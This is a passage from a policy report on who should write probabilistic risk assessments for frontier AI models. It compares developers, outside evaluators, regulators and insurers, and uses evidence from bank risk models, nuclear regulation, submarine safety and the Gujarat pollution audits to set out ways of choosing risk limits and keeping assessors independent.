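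This kind of testing seldom yields a probability of harm. Touzet and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found that published attempts at risk estimation, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely limited to measuring what models could do. Some studies, such as OpenAI's 2024 work on biological threats, also traced scenarios, but most of these covered one kind of harm and left out some of the steps between the model and the victims. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to model systemic risks, so more complete assessments may follow.

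A capability test informs only the first of the three factors in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula. The developer could also estimate the other two, or an outside evaluator, the regulator or an insurer could do so.

### The developer

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, which safeguards they added and what users have tried to do with earlier versions. They can begin an assessment before training ends and revise it whenever the model changes. They do not have to share trade secrets outside the company, and the company that profits from the model pays for the work. Doing the analysis would also help them learn where the system is weak, as the NRC hoped plant owners would learn about their plants.

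Touzet and colleagues build on a framework by Campos and others to sketch a division of labour in which the developer writes the estimate and the regulator compares it with a limit. They leave the choice of institutions to policymakers, and mention an alternative in which the developer uses the same estimates as evidence in a safety case. This alternative would give the developer more influence over the standard, because it would be arguing that the system is safe enough rather than meeting a number someone else chose.

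A developer knows much less about the world outside the company than about its own models. Its engineers may be able to measure how well a model explains a laboratory technique, but they have no special knowledge of which groups want a biological weapon or how quickly a health service would notice an outbreak.

The more familiar worry is the conflict of interest. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, accept that there is a case for making AI companies pay most of the cost of testing, since they gain the most from advanced models. But they think it is riskier to let the companies design, run and interpret the tests, especially if governments regulate based on the results. Supporters of self-assessment can reply that independent experts will audit the work. Banking regulators have tried a similar arrangement, and economists have measured its results.

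### How banks rated their own risks

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. The 1988 international rules, called Basel I, set a fixed requirement for each broad class of loan. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank calculate the requirement with its own risk models instead. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A bank that reports a lower probability needs less capital.

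In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the effect in Germany up to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models, and those 45 held about half of the loans. Supervision was fairly demanding. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk, and then had to validate it every year. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones.

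Because the approval process was slow, the researchers could compare different banks' estimates for the same firm. Suppose a firm borrowed from two of the 45 banks, and both estimated the chance that it would default in the coming year. At the first bank, the estimate determined how much capital the bank needed. At the second, the loan had not yet moved to the new rules, so the estimate did not affect the bank's capital. For the same firm in the same year, the banks' estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they affected capital.

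The estimates that affected capital were also lower than the actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. Their estimates for loans still under the old rules did not show the same bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests they knew how risky those loans were.

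Banks understated risk most where doing so saved them the most money. The understatement was worse at banks that were short of capital, and in estimates for low-risk firms, where a small cut in the estimate produces a large cut in the capital requirement. The gap between capital and losses was also wider under the version of the rules that let banks set more of the inputs.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. When an existing customer's loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. But banks underestimated default rates by more on loans issued in the 12 months after the reform than on loans issued in the 12 months before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 percentage point in 2010. The researchers think that the reform changed the banks' incentives and that their models then measured risk less well. An auditor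 looking for altered figures would probably have found very few. The journal version, *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), also concludes that banks systematically under-reported risk.

Large corporate loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each provide a share. In an American study, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined the default probabilities that 15 large banks reported to regulators for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimates with the median estimate for each loan to find banks that were regularly above or below it.

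Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks. The estimates of banks with little capital were up to 1 percentage point lower than those of banks with plenty, when the median estimate for a loan was 0.7 per cent. A gap that size could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third, and regulators calculate the capital requirement from that value.

Plosser and Santos tested whether the link between capital and risk estimates might arise because bolder banks hold less capital and worry less about their borrowers. The link remained after they controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics. It was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on loans, which would be odd if those banks were reporting what they believed. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives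 and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), again links low capital to low risk estimates.

The distortion in the banks' estimates was about a quarter, even though banks had years of default records, supervisors checked their models, and each estimate covered a single event within a year. That is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic AI risk, but AI assessors have much more freedom at each step. If an estimate multiplies three factors, a developer that set each one a quarter too low would cut the result by more than half, and nobody could detect the difference from the accident record. The economists could catch the banks because thousands of firms borrow, some default every year, and several banks rate the same firm. An AI regulator could arrange only the last of these conditions, by having more than one author assess the same model.

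Frontier developers may tend to be over-optimistic about the dangers of their systems even if they all report their honest opinions. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction and overpays. Likewise, the AI companies that most underestimate the dangers may invest and release fastest, and so take the lead.

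### An outside evaluator

Specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo test other companies' models. They have no models to sell, they see systems from several developers, and they can try new methods faster than most government agencies. Thurnherr and colleagues name flexibility and reproducibility as advantages of funding such groups.

Their memo is about designing evaluations (tests of a model's abilities or safeguards) rather than whole risk assessments. The two overlap because whoever designs a test must first decide which route to harm to examine. They describe four arrangements: a government body can design the evaluation alone, share the work with contractors, or fund others to do it independently, or the developer can design it.

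They then suggest choosing in two stages. The first is to identify which candidates have the expertise, money, security clearance and access to the model that the work requires. The second is to determine which of those candidates would be quickest and whose interests are close enough to the public's. For a candidate with a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a faulty evaluation, and how long that would take.

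Thurnherr and colleagues give two examples concerning biological weapons. In the first, a government wants to know whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon. They assign the design of this evaluation to public bodies because the evaluators may need classified information and deep access to the model. In the second, researchers study whether a model helps people use information that is not secret, and could measure how much better people do at a relevant task with the model's help. This takes knowledge of biology but little access to the model's internals, so governments could fund several outside groups to design the studies and perhaps require developers to produce some as well. Thurnherr and colleagues propose the same arrangement for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary access to the model.

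Whether anyone would notice a faulty evaluation is a useful question to ask about a PRA as well. If a developer reports that a filter stopped 95 per cent of attacks, someone else can attack the filter and count how many attempts it stops. If the developer reports that only two groups in the world would attempt a certain attack, a reviewer has no simple way to check the figure. A conflict of interest matters more in the second case because an error is much less likely to be noticed.

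An outside evaluator writing a full probabilistic risk assessment would start out knowing less about the system than the developer's staff. It would need time and the developer's help to catch up, and somebody would have to pay for work that partly repeated the developer's own. It would also lack a public mandate. Governments can accredit evaluators, but an accredited firm still doesn't answer to voters for the scenarios it leaves out.

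Thurnherr and colleagues also point out that an outside evaluator that needs repeat business from AI companies has an incentive to reach conclusions the companies like. They suggest that a public body could negotiate contracts and access on the evaluator's behalf. That would help with the financial dependence, but it would not give a small evaluator knowledge of terrorist groups or hospital capacity.

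### The regulator

A public body can see classified intelligence and has no product to sell. It also has the strongest claim to legitimacy, since the people who would bear the harm have at least some control over the government and none over a private company. Public involvement is therefore most justified where mistakes would hurt outsiders who cannot check the assessment.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at who does the checking in nine high-risk industries. Their cases, mostly from the United States, included the certification of aircraft, the approval of medical software, cyber security at nuclear plants and the auditing of company accounts. They divided each audit into three steps (designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence) and recorded who did each.

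Government bodies took a larger part where four conditions held:

- the possible harm to third parties was great;
- the risk was poorly understood;
- it was costly to check a company's claims;
- the audit involved sensitive information.

Public bodies were also more involved in industries with few firms. In aviation, they take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, while public bodies oversee the auditors.

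Frontier AI has few developers, and the researchers judge that it scores high on the four conditions. They recommend that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests of models, especially those where the tester can see some or all of the model's internal workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could handle security audits, audits of company governance, and tests that need only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs.

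Stein and colleagues say that they studied how responsibility is divided, not how well each division works. Nine cases could not establish that public auditors cause better outcomes. Their argument assumes that an auditing system works well when the auditor's strengths match the industry's problems. That is plausible, but industries can also keep a poor arrangement for decades. Their recommendation concerns audits and evaluations, so it does not follow that the public body should write the whole PRA.

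Most of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it, which would make it hard for a regulator to write the PRA itself. Aviation regulators largely avoid this problem. Thurnherr and colleagues expect government work to be expensive, and they warn that a public body could become a single point of failure if its budget fell. Officials would also struggle to keep up with developers that change their models every few months. Stein and colleagues reply that governments can build expertise by doing audits, and that nuclear and life-science regulators show that large technical staffs are possible. The NRC's experience supports part of this, since its staff could challenge plant owners' figures more easily once they had their own models.

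But a regulator that writes an assessment and then bases its decision on it is checking its own work. If the developer later discovers a missing scenario, it can blame the government for the omission. Public bodies also make convenient assumptions, as the NRC did at Susquehanna if Lochbaum's account is right. A government that wants to build a national AI industry may be as eager as any company to see a model released. A regulator is therefore better suited to supplying particular estimates, and occasionally commissioning a complete assessment, than to writing most assessments itself.

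### An insurer

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, more directly than any of the other candidates would. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes covering AI catastrophes with a structure comparable to the one the United States uses for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. As the paper describes it, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of losses from a nuclear accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

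In a 2024 paper, Trout proposes making developers liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, whether or not the developer was at fault. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure against it. Since insurers have no record of such events, he expects them to build causal models of how one could happen, as nuclear insurers do. Nuclear insurers also send specialised engineers to inspect plants. He sees the arrangement as a supplement to regulation.

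Whether insurers would do this depends on the details of the law. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares two versions. He is not entirely disinterested, because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the study.

In the first version, many AI companies must carry about $100 million of insurance against a wide range of harms. Trout expects insurers to put little effort into modelling catastrophes, exclude them where the law allows, and otherwise wait to see what claims come in. The largest developers would use captives, insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent's view of the risk, so the developer would in effect still be assessing itself.

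In the second version, only the few developers at the frontier must insure against named catastrophic risks. They would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover and could not use captive insurers. Trout thinks, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and wants governments to threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover if they refuse. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, which would give it some of the knowledge an ordinary insurer lacks.

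A premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount would imply a loss every 10 to 17 years if every claim were for the full amount and the insurer added nothing for costs, profit or uncertainty. But an insurer facing an unfamiliar risk would add a lot for uncertainty, so regulators should not read the premium as the probability of a loss. They would learn more from the model the insurer used to set it.

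Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers will find it very hard to price one AI company's risk relative to another's. Trout concedes the difficulty but replies that a government agency would struggle too, that an insurer can refuse to cover a company unless it adopts certain protections, and that even crude prices could discourage reckless expansion if they rise with the scale of a company's operations. These are decent arguments for compulsory insurance, but they do less to show that an insurer would write a good PRA, because an insurer can price by company size without estimating how a particular model would cause harm.

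Touzet and colleagues describe a related weakness in cyber security, where insurers have pushed for risk estimates in money. To keep the calculation manageable, analysts who use one leading method often assume that factors are independent or that extreme values are rare. These assumptions can lead them to understate the largest losses, including those from one attack spreading through many connected systems.

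The policy limit also caps an insurer's losses. An insurer that has sold $2 billion of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion, so it has good reason to estimate how often losses will pass $2 billion but much less reason to study what happens beyond that point. Governments can cover some of the excess, but *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) notes that they could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. For the most severe scenarios in a PRA, insurers therefore lack the incentive that makes them attractive as authors.

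### Disagreement between honest assessors

Choosing an author without a stake in the answer would remove one source of error. It would not make assessors agree.

Even banks, with all their data, disagree about the same borrower for reasons other than capital. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve to measure how much lenders' default estimates differed for the same borrower and loan. The differences were larger for larger loans and syndicates, and grew with disagreement about credit models. Lenders charged significantly more for loans on which they disagreed, even after the study controlled for known borrower and loan risks. Some of the disagreement came from incentives or private information, and some came from the models.

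Plosser and Santos mention that in 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority compared banks' estimates for a hypothetical set of loans, and these also differed from bank to bank. A bank needs no capital for a hypothetical loan, so it had little direct reason to skew its estimates, though it may have used the same models as for real loans.

These results come from lending, where the quantity to estimate is clearly defined and assessors can learn from past defaults. Two teams assessing an AI model must also agree on what counts as the harm, which routes to that harm to include, and how much a laboratory test shows about real use, so their estimates are likely to differ more.

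A single assessment cannot show how wide that spread is, even if its author is independent. The author can state a range of uncertainty, but the range reflects the scenarios and methods the author chose and leaves out any route to harm the author never considered.

### Dividing the assessment

No candidate is the best author for every part of a probabilistic risk assessment. The developer knows the model, public bodies know more about attackers, and specialists outside both know how harm would spread. They could reasonably divide the writing according to what each knows best.

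| Part of the assessment | Who should write it first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| List of scenarios | The developer, with additions from the regulator and outside specialists | Different people will think of different routes to harm |
| What the model can do | The developer for most tests, a public body for those that need classified information | The developer has the access, and others can repeat many of the tests |
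| How well safeguards work | An outside evaluator, using the developer's records | A developer gains from reporting that its own safeguards hold |
| Who would attempt misuse | A public body | It has intelligence about attackers, and outsiders cannot easily check the estimate |
| What harm would follow | Specialists whom the regulator commissions, with insurers helping on financial losses | The answer depends on hospitals, power grids and other things outside the model |
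| The combined estimate | The developer | One organisation must answer for how the parts fit together |

The last row matters because the steps affect one another. Wisakanto and colleagues warn, for example, that an unusually capable model may attract more attackers. The public body therefore has to base its estimate on the abilities that the tests found, and the specialists on harm have to assume an attacker who is using that model. If each group works alone and the developer multiplies the results, the total may leave out the effect that makes the model dangerous.

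Having the developer produce the combined estimate keeps responsibility with the company that decides to build and sell the model. It also gives the developer some room to favour itself, for example by arguing that two scenarios overlap and should not be counted twice. The developer should have to explain any change it makes to another author's figure and show the original figure beside the new one.

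This arrangement would be slower than self-assessment, and a government could not apply it to every small update. But much of the work could be reused. Estimates of attackers' intentions and of hospital capacity do not depend on which company trained the model, so a public body could prepare them once for every developer to use. This would also stop developers from competing by choosing more optimistic assumptions about the outside world.

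### Adding a second assessment

For the most serious risks, a regulator could go further and have a second team assess the same model without seeing the first team's figures. The second team would have to choose its own scenarios and numbers. A reviewer starts with the first team's and asks whether each is defensible, but a long series of defensible choices can still bias the result in one direction.

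Suppose that a developer and an outside team both estimate the yearly chance that someone will use a model to cause a certain disaster.

| Step | Developer | Outside team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Someone misuses it, given the capability | 0.00125 a year | 0.0125 a year | 10 |
| Harm follows, given misuse | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Result | 1 in 40,000 a year | 1 in 2,000 a year | 20 |

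In this invented case, the two teams' results differ by a factor of 20, which would alarm a regulator that saw only the bottom row. The steps show that the teams agree about the model and disagree mostly about attackers, so better information about who might misuse the model could resolve much of the disagreement, while more tests of the model would do little. With both assessments, the regulator would also know that its decision depends on an open question, which it could easily miss if it had only the developer's estimate of 1 in 40,000.

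Over time, the comparisons could also reveal a bias. If neither the developer nor the outside team were biased, the developer's figure should be lower on about half of the steps where they differ. If ten such steps were independent, it would be lower on all of them only about once in a thousand times. In practice the steps would not be independent, since one optimistic belief about safeguards might affect several. The developer may also know something that justifies its lower figures. Plosser and Santos faced the same difficulty, and checked whether the gap in estimates grew with a bank's need for capital. An AI regulator could check whether a developer's estimates fall furthest below the outside team's when a model is close to the legal limit.

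Assessors may report risk more honestly simply because a second estimate exists. Only 0.1 per cent of the German firms that Behn and colleagues studied had ratings from an outside agency, but banks under-reported the risk of those firms less. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low risk when the supervisor had another figure to compare it with. The group of rated firms is too small to prove this.

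Plosser and Santos raise the opposite danger, that a bank which expects its figures to be compared will report what it thinks the other banks will report. Two AI assessors might likewise converge on a number that seems respectable. To prevent this, the regulator should collect both teams' figures before either sees the other's, and should not penalise a team just because its figures differ. It should also keep the original figures after the teams have discussed them. The NRC loses some of the benefit of having separate reactor models when it alters its own to match a licensee's, and an AI regulator would lose the same benefit if revised figures replaced the originals.

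The two teams need to answer the same question. If one counts only deaths and the other includes economic damage, or if one looks a year ahead and the other looks ten, the comparison will mostly reflect the difference in definitions. But if the regulator also gives them a common list of scenarios and a common method, they may repeat each other's omissions. It is safer for the regulator to specify the harm, the period and the version of the model, and let each team list the ways the harm could happen before they exchange lists.

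Too few people can write these assessments for every model to get a full second one. The best candidates for a second assessment are scenarios with very severe harm, and those in which the developer's estimate is close to the limit or depends on a step that nobody can test. In the example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would fall between the two teams' estimates, so the second assessment could change the decision. If both teams had put the risk below 1 in a million, the 20-fold difference between their estimates would hardly have mattered.

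## Setting the method and the acceptable level of risk in advance

A regulator should set the risk limit and the method for measuring against it before an assessment begins. Suppose an assessor believes that a model adds 1 in 15,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people anywhere in the world. The model meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the assessor measures the risk over one year, but fails if the assessor measures it over two, because the added risk is then about 1 in 7,500. The assessor could bring the figure down again by counting only attacks in the developer's own country, or only those that kill at least 10,000 people. All of these choices are defensible, so an assessor who makes them after seeing the result can decide whether the model passes without changing any belief about it.

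A company that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that setting a risk threshold beforehand can prevent this. A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. But they point out that a fixed limit gives companies more reason to produce low estimates. A developer that knows the limit is 1 in 10,000 gains a lot from an estimate of 1 in 11,000, and AI risk is uncertain enough that it can easily produce one. The regulator therefore has to set the method in advance as well as the limit.

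Ziosi and colleagues note that making these choices early is hard in practice, because developers keep updating frontier models and may not know enough at the start to set sensible objectives. A regulator could let assessors change the method partway through, as long as they record why and also report the result under the original method.

### What to settle beforehand

The nuclear industry's PRA standard covers the technical work in detail. A standard for AI would have to settle some more basic points as well:

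- which harms count, and how directly the model must cause them;
- which scenarios to include, and whether to judge them singly or together;
- what period and territory the estimate covers;
- what to compare the model with;
- how to choose experts and combine their estimates;
- how to report uncertainty.

On causation, Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit that covers only the direct effects of developing, releasing or using a model. This limit would cover an attack by someone using the model, but not hardship among workers who lose their jobs to AI.

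How scenarios are grouped matters because a narrow group carries only part of the total risk. US rocket launch regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, almost the same as the old limits combined. If an AI developer could split biological misuse into ten scenarios and compare each with the full limit, every scenario might pass even though the combined risk was far too high.

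Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' yearly planning, but a group using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, and a one-year estimate would miss that risk. They also think the risk may have to be counted worldwide, because companies offer their models globally.

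Choosing what to compare a model with is harder. Cyberattacks happened before frontier AI, so it makes sense to measure how much a model adds to the existing risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare their models with different things, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the limit on added yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and each new model adds 1 in 20,000 compared with the one before. Ten models would each pass, but together they would add 1 in 2,000. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the baseline at a particular date, or by limiting the total risk as well as the increase.

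The choice of experts can also determine whether a model passes. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1 in 2,000, 1 in 8,000, 1 in 12,000, 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 100,000. The median, 1 in 12,000, meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Without the most optimistic expert, the median rises to about 1 in 9,600 and the model fails. The standard should therefore specify what qualifications the experts need, who picks them, and when an assessor may leave out an estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material and releasing it, so that nobody can easily steer the total. Someone would then have to check how the steps affect one another.

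### Who should fix the limit

In the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies usually define acceptable risk, and companies have to show that they meet the definition. Behrens and Özcan compared those industries with AI in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* and found that AI companies mostly governed themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They could state these thresholds as capabilities, risk estimates or something else.

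Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They also think regulators have better incentives than companies to choose thresholds that suit society as a whole. Where regulators have not set thresholds, Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their own, because a company that releases a model is already accepting some level of risk.

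A company can also change a limit or promise it set for itself. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic's original policy included a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause training. The company later removed that promise, although the March 2025 version of the policy still committed it to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. A regulator can change its limits too, but it can be required to do so publicly and explain why.

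It is less clear how a regulator should choose the number. Koessler and colleagues describe three methods: copying other industries, weighing costs against benefits, and looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. Most regulators appear to have copied other industries. Copying gives little guidance for AI because existing limits vary so much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Limits differ even for the same kind of plant. Behrens and Özcan give the limit on reactor failure as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France.

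Regulators also disagree about how much worse a large accident is than several small ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. Risk analysts cannot determine the right ratio from their data because it depends on how much a society fears very large accidents, which is a good reason for a legislature, or a regulator that has consulted the public, to choose it.

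A regulator can set two limits on risk instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Two limits would suit AI better than one, because a small error in the risk estimate would be less likely to turn an approval into a refusal.

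### Capability thresholds for now

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds in principle, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model the routes to harm and work out how capable a model could become before it needed extra safeguards to keep the risk within that limit. Its staff would then test for that level of capability. They can much more reliably measure whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen than estimate the chance of an attack.

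Under this advice, the risk estimate would inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or the regulator, or carry out further tests. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight as they became more reliable.

Since 2024, more companies have published policies, researchers such as Wisakanto and colleagues have proposed better methods, and the European Union has published its code of practice. But in February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly used capability thresholds in place of limits on risk. Some linked their thresholds to scenarios of harm, but these usually showed that a harm was possible without showing how likely it was. Collman and colleagues had reviewed five companies' policies, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept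 after applying its safeguards. Judging by these published policies, companies have adopted capability thresholds without first setting the risk limits meant to justify them.

### Whether the estimates are reliable enough

The main objection to legal limits on AI risk is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to apply them. Koessler and colleagues treat this as the strongest argument against risk thresholds. They add that a developer could skew an estimate in its own favor and still produce a plausible figure.

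The US Navy excludes such estimates from one of its most successful safety programmes. On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but investigators believe a pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room. During the submarine's last shipyard visit, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 joints of that type and found 14 per cent of them substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been substandard.

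The Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The programme covers only whether the hull stays watertight and whether the submarine can recover from flooding. To certify a submarine, officials need "objective quality evidence", which means facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Rear Admiral Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence there is no basis for certification, however well someone did the work (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). According to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, the programme does not use probabilistic risk assessments because they usually cannot be verified.

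Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the earlier rate it would have lost about 13. Submarines and crew training also changed, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE, let alone from leaving out probabilities. The programme also had lapses. Sullivan described a mid-1980s review that found past success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than firm requirements.

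SUBSAFE is a good argument for demanding evidence that a second person can check and for keeping a certificate's scope narrow. Its exclusion of probabilities is harder to copy. Naval engineers know which welds and valves keep the water out and can test each one, but a neural network has no such parts. An AI regulator that relied only on verifiable facts would know how a model did in tests and whether the developer had installed certain safeguards, but not how likely anyone was to come to harm.

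Without a published estimate, the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow the model, and someone would be making a rough guess at the risk in private. Collman and colleagues argue that developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and update it as they learn more. They are not neutral, because they expect honest figures to show that the risk is unacceptable, but a developer that expects the opposite has just as much reason to publish its figures. If it also states its assumptions, other people can challenge them.

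A rough estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. If the assessor's range runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the true risk could be 50 times the top of the range and still be below the limit. Wide bands make this easy to see. Estimates are least useful when the range includes the limit, and the regulator can then ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards.

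### Pairing estimates with fixed requirements

Regulators in other sectors rarely rely on probabilities alone. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic assessments with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. Submarines can fit this finding despite SUBSAFE's rule because the Navy handles other hazards, such as fires and reactor accidents, under separate programmes.

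Nuclear power shows why probability estimates and design rules work well together. Leveson (2020) explains in *Safety III* that a serious reactor accident requires a disturbance, a failed protection system and failed physical barriers. Analysts get a very low probability by assuming that these events are independent. Suppose a disturbance happens once in 10 years, and the protection system and the barriers each fail 1 time in 100. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 100,000 a year. But if whatever disables the protection system always disables the barriers too, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Designers of nuclear plants must also ensure that no single failure of an active component, such as a pump, disables any barrier. An inspector can check this without knowing the probabilities.

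An AI developer might multiply the chance that a user gets past a model's training to refuse dangerous requests by the chance that the user also gets past a separate filter. The result would be too low if one trick could defeat both. A regulator could require the developer to show that the filter stops attacks known to defeat the training. It could also require at least two people to approve any copying of the model's files. These requirements would limit the damage from a bad estimate, but they would not guarantee that the model itself behaves safely. Touzet and colleagues think such guarantees will need new research, because developers cannot yet explain in detail how their models work.

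### How the rule for uncertainty decides a case

A regulator that sets a limit must also specify which part of an uncertain estimate has to meet it. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The assessor's median estimate is 1 in 20,000, so the assessor thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below that. The assessor's 95th percentile is 1 in 500, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that the risk is even higher. This estimate meets the limit if the regulator uses the median, but not if it uses the 95th percentile.

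| Figure that must meet the limit | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 20,000 a year | Pass |
| Mean | About 1 in 1,600 a year | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 500 a year | Fail |

If the uncertainty in this invented case follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that range over several factors of ten, the mean is much higher than the median because the small chance of a very high risk raises it. On the same assumption, there is about a 38 per cent chance that the model's true risk is over the limit, even though the model passes on the median.

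The choice of rule also affects how developers behave. With a median rule, a developer gains nothing by reducing its uncertainty, since a wide range passes as easily as a narrow one with the same median. With a 95th-percentile rule, it can turn a failure into a pass by gathering evidence that rules out the worst possibilities, or by claiming more confidence than it has. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is greater and harder to reverse, which favours the 95th percentile for catastrophic risks. A regulator that uses it should test the assessors on questions with known answers, to check that the truth exceeds their 95th percentile only about 1 time in 20.

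## Keeping assessors and reviewers independent

Even a detailed method leaves room for judgement, and an assessor or reviewer who depends on the developer may judge in the developer's favour. A developer's own assessment cannot be independent, so independence matters most for the outside evaluators who review that assessment or write a second one.

A developer can gain influence over an outside evaluator in several ways:

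- by selecting it from among its competitors;
- by paying it;
- by ending the contract or declining to renew it;
- through other ties, such as consulting work, friendships or the prospect of a job;
- by controlling the text that the evaluator publishes.

A rule that blocks one of these can leave the others open. For example, American nuclear plant owners cannot have a PRA's authors review it, but they still approve every reviewer.

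### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original rules, each factory hired and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants and report to the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

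These safeguards failed. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board believed the reports were inaccurate and hardly looked at them.

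Duflo and three other economists worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half of the plants at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- the auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
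- staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated 20 per cent of the auditor's readings without warning;
- in the second year, the fee varied from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the colleges' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

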